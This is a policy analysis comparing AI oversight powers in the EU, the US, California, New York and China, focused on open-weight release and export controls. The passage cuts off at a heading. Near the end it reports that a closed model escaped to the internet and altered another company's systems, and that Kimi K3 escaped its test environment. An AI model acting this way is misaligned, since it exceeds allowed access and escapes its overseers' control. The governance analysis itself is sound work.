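On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers could volunteer new models for government review. Ten days later the Commerce Department used an export law to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Because governments can use laws that weren't written for AI, it helps to compare legal systems by whether officials can demand information about a model, test it, restrict its release, recall it or punish its developer. Publishing a model's weights greatly changes some of these powers.

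### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials the fullest set of formal powers. It puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the European market. Uploading weights that people in Europe can download counts as placing a model on that market, even if the developer is in Beijing or California.

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, describe the model's architecture and use, and license the model so that anyone can use, change and redistribute it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence is too restrictive if it allows only research or makes large companies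 ask for permission. Meta's Llama licence appears to fail this test because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

Publication only partly justifies exempting developers from the documentation requirement, because the documentation would also have recorded how they collected and filtered their data.

The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. Their providers must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public, although some make little sense for an open-weight model. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once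 anyone can download them, and a developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

Someone who alters another developer's model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines set the line at a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Suppose the original has 100 billion weights and took 10^25 operations to train, so the line is about 3.3 × 10^24. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning takes six operations per weight for each token. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 305 million tokens to attack their filtered models, and the same amount of fine-tuning would here take

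6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.8 × 10^20 operations

This is about 1/18,000 of the amount that would make the person who did it a provider. The threshold sensibly exempts small businesses that adapt a model to their own work, but it also exempts nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result. Other laws may still apply to those people.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, who may get access through an API or to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

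These powers are worded the same for open-weight and closed models, but their practical value differs. Testers can study published weights without the Commission's right of access, though they still need it for training records. A recall order would require a developer to take down its own page, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but would not remove other people's copies. *Beyond the Binary* warned in 2025 that current governance frameworks were not equipped for such risks.

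How well fines work depends on whether the developer has something to lose in Europe. Three per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue would be about $3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. A fine at that limit, around a sixth of the company's revenue that year, would hurt the company if the Commission could collect it.

There is little enforcement to judge yet, because the powers are only a few months old and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

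### Voluntary review in the United States

Trump's June order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of cyber skills, with which the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to:

- ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition;
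- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model;
- help choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

Section 3 of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for publishing a model. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the order did not prevent the Commerce Department from sending its letter to Anthropic.

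The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive model details would be a target for attackers.

On 4 August officials previewed the resulting framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They have not published it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the developer would restrict its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials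 encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

The framework excluded open-weight models, and one clause ruled out interpreting it as restricting them after release. This seems backwards, because review before release is most useful when nobody can recall the model afterwards. The exclusion is easier to defend as long as new dangerousskills appear first in closed models, which is an assumption behind AISI's idea of preparation time.

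Officials may have had doubts too. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry at the same meeting that they might add open-weight models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models once they reached the level of the leading models.

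The outcome is unclear. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. More than a month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. Because the document is secret, the reported change is hard to confirm, and developers of open-weight models can't plan around it.

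A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers, so the big companies know rules that their smaller rivals don't. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, because developers could train a model to do badly on a published test but gain no such advantage from knowing who conducts the review or how long it takes.

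Adding open-weight models to the framework would mainly affect American developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework relies on cooperation with developers and was not designed for laboratories in rival countries. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so voluntary review would miss the models that worry American officials most.

### State laws and bills before Congress

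California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers.

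Under California's law, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so developers that publish weights still have these duties. Large developers must also describe how they protect their unreleased weights, a requirement that sensibly excludes weights they have already published. However, Z.ai's 2025 revenue was too low for the law to require it to publish a plan. The law also gives the state no power to test a model, block its release or recall it.

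New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a new office will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision would have mattered most for open weights, but the final version dropped it.

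Proposals in Congress range from disclosure to compulsory testing. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules on what developers disclose about their training data. That would help auditors of open-weight models, because training data is often the main thing they lack. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before release, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing.

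Federal legislation could also remove state powers. Pillsbury, a law firm, described a bipartisan draft in June that would create national rules and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress overrode state incident-reporting requirements without replacing them, officials would know less about both open and closed models.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was based on the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require one company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a confidential letter. This lets the bureau act quickly and precisely without writing a new regulation, and the public may not learn that it has acted.

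#### How using a chatbot became an export

Sending a model file to another country is plainly an export. Answering a foreigner's question with a model that stays in an American data centre is much less obviously one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out how the department got from one to the other:

1. The regulations treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat this as sending it to that person's country.
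2. The letter applied this idea of "release" to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred release of either model to foreign nationals without a licence.
3. Anthropic therefore had to treat a foreigner's use of the chatbot as a transfer of the model.

The weak point is the claim that a user who gets an answer has received the model's technology. The bureau decided in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone using Fable sees a reply but not the weights, architecture or source code.

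The department's best answer is that hosted access makes distillation possible. But programmers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to something like its source code. Under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States still isn't a deemed export. It is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently.

The letter had other problems. It cited a rule on military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. It also did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

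Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, because the user certainly receives the answer. According to Just Security, today's leading models can probably produce such information, including technical data on weapons. But the Commerce Department's letter named the models rather than their answers, and a rule about particular answers would not have justified blocking all the others.

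These objections are strong, but no court settled them before the department lifted the controls. Export control decisions are also unusually hard to challenge, because Congress exempted decisions under the main statute from the ordinary rules for reviewing agency actions. A company with a good legal argument may therefore still have to obey for months.

#### Why published weights largely escape

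The law applies much more clearly to the weights themselves than to hosted access, where its application is doubtful. A company that privately gave a model file to a foreign laboratory would probably be releasing technology in the ordinary sense. But the regulations don't apply to "published" software, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, so they mostly don't cover weights that anyone can download.

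The one American rule written specifically for model weights also exempted models with published weights. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to control models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that policymakers had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier, and made clear that the administration opposed export controls on them (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)).

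The Commerce Department narrowed the exemption for published material in 2020, so files that let a machine make gun parts remain subject to export controls even when somebody posts them online. The department could try to do the same for dangerous weights, but probably only American developers would comply, and some of them would sue.

Another objection, published in Just Security, is that export controls would require a developer to check who was downloading its model, which would end open access for everyone. Such controls would also do nothing about an American who misused the model at home.

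#### Points where controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls need the right chokepoint. Tracing a model from its chips to its users could help identify one.

Controls on chips take effect before a model exists and don't depend on how the developer plans to release it, but they may encourage open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. If they publish the weights, customers can run the models on their own computers.

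After training, one company holds the weights in a single file. The legal basis for controlling them is strongest at this point, and an order could prevent their release. But to issue one in time, officials would need to know what the model could do while it was still private. The voluntary framework could have provided that information, but in August it left out open-weight models.

Distillation depends on hosted access to a closed model, so that access is another point where governments could intervene. Restricting it might slow distillation, but the legal basis is as doubtful as it was for Fable. A closed developer can also look for the unusual volume of requests that distillation needs and block the accounts responsible, without cutting off every user of a particular nationality.

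The government can also act against an open-weight model's developer by putting the company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list restricts what others may send to a company, not what they may receive from it, so it doesn't stop them from downloading the company's models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and CAISI still downloaded its GLM-5.2 model in 2026. SiliconANGLE was therefore wrong to report that adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the list, which the department considered in 2025, "would have effectively banned U.S. companies from accessing their models without a license".

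A ban on imports would be more direct. Harvard Law Review found that Executive Order 13873, an existing order on foreign technology, suited the Fable case badly because its purpose was to control imports from adversaries. That purpose makes it rather well suited to Chinese models. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software. People who already had the software could keep running it, but without updates it soon became much less useful. An AI model loses its usefulness more slowly, since an old copy keeps answering questions exactly as before.

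Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the White House could also use Treasury sanctions against Chinese open-weight laboratories. But the sanctions law protects the free flow of "informational materials", and it is unclear whether these include model weights.

The Fable case also shows the limits of controlling one company's model. Within days of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and marketed it as available across borders, according to Lawfare. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That overstates GLM-5.2's abilities, since testers found it months behind the leading closed models. But foreign customers had just lost access to Fable, and Z.ai was offering a file that nobody could take back. According to CSIS's *Anthropic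 and the Export Control Dilemma*, officials always have to choose between controlling too little and controlling too much. In this case the control was too broad, and it helped to advertise models it couldn't restrict.

### Free speech and licences for weights

American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that make people get official permission before they publish something. Requiring a licence to release model weights could be a prior restraint if weights count as speech.

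The closest precedent is a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused to let him share either the source code or an academic paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint, as Lawfare recounts. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so the case left less binding law than one might expect from its fame.

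Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. People can read source code, and programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. Mark and Scher still regard restrictions on open release as a form of prior restraint, so a licensing law could face a First Amendment challenge even if they are right about the weights.

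Others would protect models more or less than this. One article in Lawfare argues that language models are so closely derived from human expression that courts should treat them as "pure speech". A law restricting what they express would then need a compelling purpose and narrow drafting. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's user and everyone at OpenAI may disagree with its opinion about the best Beatle, so it is hard to say whose speech that opinion is. It accepts that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional. The reply is more convincing about a model's answers than about the publication of its weights, because a researcher who posts weights to show how a model works may well be trying to communicate something.

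Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the uncertainty is a reason to build protections for speech into any licensing scheme from the start. These might resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where censors had to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and prove their case there. An AI licensing office might similarly have 30 days to test the weights, after which the developer could publish unless the office persuaded a judge that the danger was serious. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, was confidential and took effect at once, before any judge had seen it.

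Disclosure laws face a milder version of the same problem because they compel companies to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that state laws requiring AI companies to publish information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case. If the companies win, states could lose some of their access to information, which is the main thing they get from their AI laws.

### China

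China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect the service and ask about the training data, and the provider must stop illegal output and retrain the model to prevent it. The rules don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there, so publishing weights for users abroad is subject to much less regulation than running a public chatbot in mainland China.

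In practice, the Chinese government doesn't need a specific rule to block the release of model weights. Webster thinks it could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing them, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, though officials may have known little about the risks when the models came out.

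Official Chinese policy supports both openness and control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, the country's leader, called for open source and sharing, and many observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that the same speech called for security and "controllability", and that Chinese officials have long insisted on both development and security. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two.

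Open release has benefited China so far by putting Chinese models into products around the world, helping start-ups attract investors and talent, and challenging the high prices of American companies. It is less obvious what might turn officials against it. Webster doubts that they fear dissidents with open-weight models, because Chinese platforms check identities and monitor posts, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to change officials' minds.

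Webster wrote in August, when British and American testers still rated the best Chinese models well behind American ones at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so officials have more reason to worry. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September 2026. Earlier versions were guidance from a standards committee and carried no penalties of their own, so they were better evidence of what worried officials than of what officials could enforce.

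Lawfare mentions emerging reports that Beijing is considering a firmer measure, export controls on new open-weight models. If it adopts them, the supply of strong open weights could shrink quickly, since most come from a few Chinese companies. Foreign governments would have had no say in the decision and could do little beyond keeping the copies they already had.

### Powers on paper and powers used

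The table compares what each government can do. The last column gives the effect of publishing the weights, which is similar everywhere.

| Power | European Union | US federal government | California and New York | China | When the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, from providers | Mostly voluntary | Published reports and incident reports | Yes, from public services | Training records remain private; developers know little about use |
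| Test | Yes | By agreement with the developer | No | Yes, for public services | Anyone can test, but usually after release |
| Restrict release | Yes, for serious systemic risk | Possibly, through export controls | No | Yes, formally or informally | Too late |
| Recall | Yes | Possible for hosted models, on disputed grounds | No | Yes, for services in China | Only official pages and cooperative hosts |
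| Punish | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Penalties for breaking export law | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Yes | Developers are easy to identify, private users often aren't |

Governments' actions have been quite different from what their laws would suggest. The United States has the weakest AI law of the three powers, yet it is the one that shut down a leading model worldwide. The EU has an explicit power to recall models but has had only a few months to use it. China probably has the greatest practical control over its own developers, and the leading ones have kept publishing weights.

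A government with clear powers but little experience may wait too long to act. One that improvises may act within hours on a weak legal basis, and companies can't predict what will prompt it. Stated policy is also a poor guide to what a government will do. Kratsios supported open weights in 2025, but officials still discussed sanctions on Chinese laboratories a year later.

### Whether a ban on open weights would work

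By the summer of 2026, some American officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could even implement a ban, and what it would mean for countries that want to control their own technology.

A ban on Chinese models would be hard to define. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. The study of two million Hugging Face models by Xu and colleagues suggests that this difficulty would be common. If outsiders often can't establish which licence a derivative inherited, customs officials and company lawyers would struggle to establish its country of origin.

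A ban would work best against organisations that the government can find. Hugging Face could take down the official files, American cloud companies could stop offering the model, and banks and hospitals would mostly stop using it because they obey the law and undergo audits. A ban would affect criminals least, because they could download a copy from a foreign site and would already be breaking more serious laws.

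Governments can oversee the use of large open models somewhat more easily than small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in its memory. Most people who wanted to run it would have to rent machines, and a government could require rental companies to check what their larger customers were doing. This would make misuse harder, but it would also mean inspecting the work of legitimate customers, and companies abroad could ignore the rule. The rule also wouldn't cover people running a model small enough for a laptop, because they wouldn't need to rent machines.

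Conditions on use may be easier to enforce than a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before anyone can sell them in the United States. This would give a developer that wanted American business customers, even one based in Beijing, a reason to submit its model for testing before publishing the weights. Tech Policy Press also calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says they shouldn't be exempt from rules on reducing risk.

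Market access is a weaker incentive for a developer that gives its model away and earns little in the United States. Such a company could fail the tests, or never take them, and still publish the weights. American hosts and businesses would have to refuse the model, but the person planning to attack the water plant could still download it from servers in other countries.

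## How oversight capacity should bear on the decision to release weights

Developers usually decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights, and they have no common standard. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Researchers, think tanks, companies and one American agency have proposed rules, but they disagree about who has to prove what before release, and about how much it should matter that nobody can correct every copy afterwards.

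### What the loss of correction costs

This illustrative calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose a newly released model has a fault that people use for harm ten times a day, and we count the harmful uses over 180 days.

If the model is closed, the developer finds the fault on day 20 and fixes it for everyone on day 22, after 10 × 22 = 220 harmful uses. If the weights are public, more people are looking, so someone finds the fault on day 10 and publishes a repaired version on day 12, after 120 harmful uses. The repair then reaches the people responsible for 60% of the harmful use. The other 40% continues at four uses a day for 168 days, which adds 672 and brings the total to 792.

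To match the closed model, the repair would have to reach a share *a* of the harmful use such that

120 + 1,680 × (1 − a) = 220

which gives *a* ≈ 94%.

| Case | Harmful uses in 180 days |
|---|---|
| Closed, fault found on day 20 | 220 |
| Closed, fault found on day 100 | 1,020 |
| Open, found on day 10, fix reaches 60% of harmful use | 792 |
| Open, found on day 10, fix reaches 94% | about 220 |
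| Open, found on day 10, nobody who causes harm adopts the fix | 1,800 |

With 60% adoption of the repair, open release does better if the closed developer takes more than about 77 days to notice the fault. The last row describes deliberate misuse, because a person who wants the fault has no reason to install the repair. Finding the fault sooner then doesn't change the total.

The result also depends on the period counted. After a year, the closed model's total is still 220, while the open model's has grown to 1,532 at the same 60% adoption.

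The calculation overstates the harm that closed release prevents, because it treats every blocked use as a harm prevented. Between day 22 and day 180, the developer blocks 1,580 harmful uses. If the people behind half of those uses switch to another model, 790 of the uses happen anyway and the total for closed release rises to 1,010. The amount of harm prevented therefore depends on which other models are available. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of either kind of release, and it counts a scam email and a biological attack as one use each.

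### Keeping weights open and building state capacity

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness. It favoured monitoring.

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the arguments on each side. Restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons. But they would hamper safety research, and they would achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. They could also miss real harms, since people make sexual images of children with models far smaller than the agency's threshold of ten billion weights for a potentially dangerous model.

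Monitoring would give the government time to hire staff and learn which risks are real. NTIA conceded that monitoring would be expensive, would burden small companies with reporting, and could waste public money if officials did it badly. It also recommended that the government define which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and that independent researchers get access to some closed models.

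Two years later the United States has built only part of this capacity. CAISI can assess a leading open-weight model in about three weeks, but its $11 million budget limits it to a few models. Responding to faults is harder, because a government that finds one on day 10 can't repair the copies already downloaded. It can only warn people, help them protect themselves and prosecute those who cause harm. This rule therefore works when potential victims can defend themselves in time, but it offers little protection against a harm that nobody can repair or guard against.

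### Restricting only for demonstrated marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase harm from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model that repeats instructions a person could find in a library adds little risk. On this view, a government should restrict openness only where someone has shown that it adds a substantial risk.

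Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. They concluded that the research couldn't establish how large the risk was, though defenders of open weights sometimes cite the survey as evidence that it is low. They did judge the risk low in a few cases, including the automated discovery of software flaws. That judgment was reasonable in February 2024, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that marginal risk would change as models and defences did.

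#### Choosing a baseline

The answer depends heavily on what one compares the new model with. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well. Compared with those open-weight models, gpt-oss added almost nothing. But this baseline exists because other developers had already published their weights, perhaps with less care. If each developer may justify a release by comparing it with the last one, the least cautious developer sets the standard for all of them.

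A closed model is a poor baseline for judging what an open-weight release adds, because its developer controls who can use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, but anyone can download Kimi, while Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos 5. Comparing only their abilities would miss the access that Kimi's release added. A useful comparison has to cover who could use the ability before the release, as well as whether the ability existed.

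#### Small additions that accumulate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects that risks can compound over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose a reviewer approves any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. After 20 correctly approved releases that each add the full 5%, the risk would be 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its original level.

A reviewer could avoid this by comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date as well as with the latest models. Tse and colleagues suggest a similar check, a periodic review of whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. But a fixed baseline may lead a government to block a model even when blocking it would protect nobody because an equivalent is already on thousands of computers.

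#### Marginal risk for different people

Releasing a model's weights can add a lot to one group's abilities and hardly anything to another's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. It distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights, copy a hosted model or wait for a foreign one, from opportunists, who use whatever is easy to get. Defenders such as small software projects often lack the sophisticated attackers' alternatives, so withholding a model may delay defenders longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

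Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate λ per year. If a release gives a group an ability worth *q*, the expected gain from release at time *t*, compared with withholding, is

gain = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, the attackers have therefore gained 39% of the ability's full value from release, and the defenders 50%. Opportunists, who have almost no substitutes, gain nearly 100%.

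These rates are assumed rather than measured, and each of the four policies that Commey compared, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, came out best for some values. A government can use Commey's model to identify what to measure, but not to decide what to do. The argument that "the bad guys will get it anyway" applies to intelligence agencies and organised criminals, but not to the much larger number of people who would misuse an AI model only if it were free and easy to run.

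### Applying the same review to open and closed models

The White House's voluntary framework left out open-weight models when officials previewed it in August. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that any reason to supervise the safety of closed models is also a reason to supervise open ones. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet through a misconfigured test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and it would be strange if that plan excused the company from testing whether the new version might do the same.

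Amodei takes a similar position for Anthropic. The company opposes a ban on open weights, partly because criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, would ignore it. It wants mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks for all sufficiently capable models, with weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, exempt. The tests would determine whether open models are more dangerous. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global and include China.

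Critics suspect commercial motives behind calls for more scrutiny of open models. Axios notes that closed developers benefit from such scrutiny, and that David Sacks and others fear "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. An exemption for weaker models helps start-ups only until they build a strong one. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that people fine-tune and combine open models so quickly that a test of the original could be obsolete within days, and that users might wrongly take the result as official approval of whatever version they had.

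MacCarthy responds to the problem of removable safeguards by pointing out that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true but not very helpful, since a closed provider can watch for both and cut off the customer. A better answer is for the reviewer to run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

A review also needs consequences for models that fail it. MacCarthy would ban those models and enforce the ban through hosting platforms and cloud companies, much as governments ban guns although some criminals still get them. Like a ban on Chinese models, this would do little about models small enough to run at home. MacCarthy accepts that the hardest cases are abroad and would make access to the American market depend on passing the review. That requirement would also give the United States leverage in talks with China.

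Even if open and closed models take the same tests, they may need different pass marks. Suppose the water-plant model can plan an attack once its refusals are removed. A closed developer might reasonably release it with filters and monitoring, but a developer who publishes the weights can't rely on either, so the same result should lead to a different decision.

### Lower danger thresholds for open release

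Tse and colleagues, at the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, build this difference into their framework of November 2026. They judge a release by four things together:

- **the deployment environment**, meaning where and under what controls people will use the model;
- **the threat sources**, meaning who might cause harm with it, on purpose or by accident;
- **the enabling capability**, meaning what a well-resourced person could get out of the weights after fine-tuning;
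- **societal resilience**, meaning how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment more varied and gives every kind of attacker access at once, so the same ability should count as dangerous at a lower level than it would behind an API.

The result puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the model needs restrictions, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting while the developer considers publication. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

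The reasoning is sound, but the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be. No single figure would suit every case, because the increase in misuse depends on how much the controls on a hosted service would have stopped. If they stop 80% of attempted misuse, publishing the weights allows five times as much, but if they stop 20%, it allows 1.25 times as much. The safety margin for open models should therefore be larger where closed developers monitor well and act on what they see.

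The framework doesn't resolve how to account for differences in societal resilience. Tse and colleagues say the same model may be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but a developer can't publish weights only for countries with well-defended hospitals. Either the threshold is based on the least prepared country, which might prevent most releases of strong models, or the developer decides which countries' risks to accept.

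They also exclude loss of control (a model acting against its operators' intentions) from the risks they examine, because they see no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. This exclusion seems hasty. According to MacCarthy, cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment. A developer can switch off a closed model with such a tendency, but their main argument, that nobody can withdraw published weights, applies here too.

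Any threshold requires measurements accurate enough to tell which side of it a model falls on. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that an open model that clears a badly drawn threshold spreads around the world, and people can adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design. A simpler alternative would be to keep open models some distance behind the best closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes this, but grants that risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while those at the frontier may be unfamiliar. A fixed delay would need less measurement than a danger threshold, but it would also hold back harmless models, and it depends on closed developers reaching each dangerous capability first.

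### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* treats release as a series of decisions. At each step, the company, which publishes open-weight models, would choose the most open option the evidence supports. Defenders could get early access through an API to find and patch weaknesses. Some could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build defensive tools, while vetted safety researchers studied its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. A model might stay at any stage indefinitely.

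Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it profits from one of the stages it recommends. The stage still has a real advantage, because it gives customers much of the freedom that weights would, while the company can monitor them and revoke their access.

Thinking Machines did not need such a long process for its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested them internally, had four outside organisations look for different dangers, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. None of the results showed a material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, so it published the weights. This marginal-risk decision was easy because neither model was among the most capable. The company says its approach will have to change as its models improve. It has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would halt the process,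 or how to measure whether society is ready.

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes opening models only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively reduce the risks. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, ask for evidence of danger before restricting a model. When the evidence is weak, as it usually is for a new model, the two approaches lead to opposite decisions.

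The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, also suggests that only verified users should get the weights of some future models. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* compares this to databases of medical records such as UK Biobank, which approve each researcher. The comparison is imperfect because a single verified user who leaks the weights makes them public. Kapoor and colleagues cite what happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023 as a demonstration that such limits are hard to enforce. CFG mentions a safer version in which researchers work with the model in a closed environment and never receive the weights.

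#### How long a stage must last

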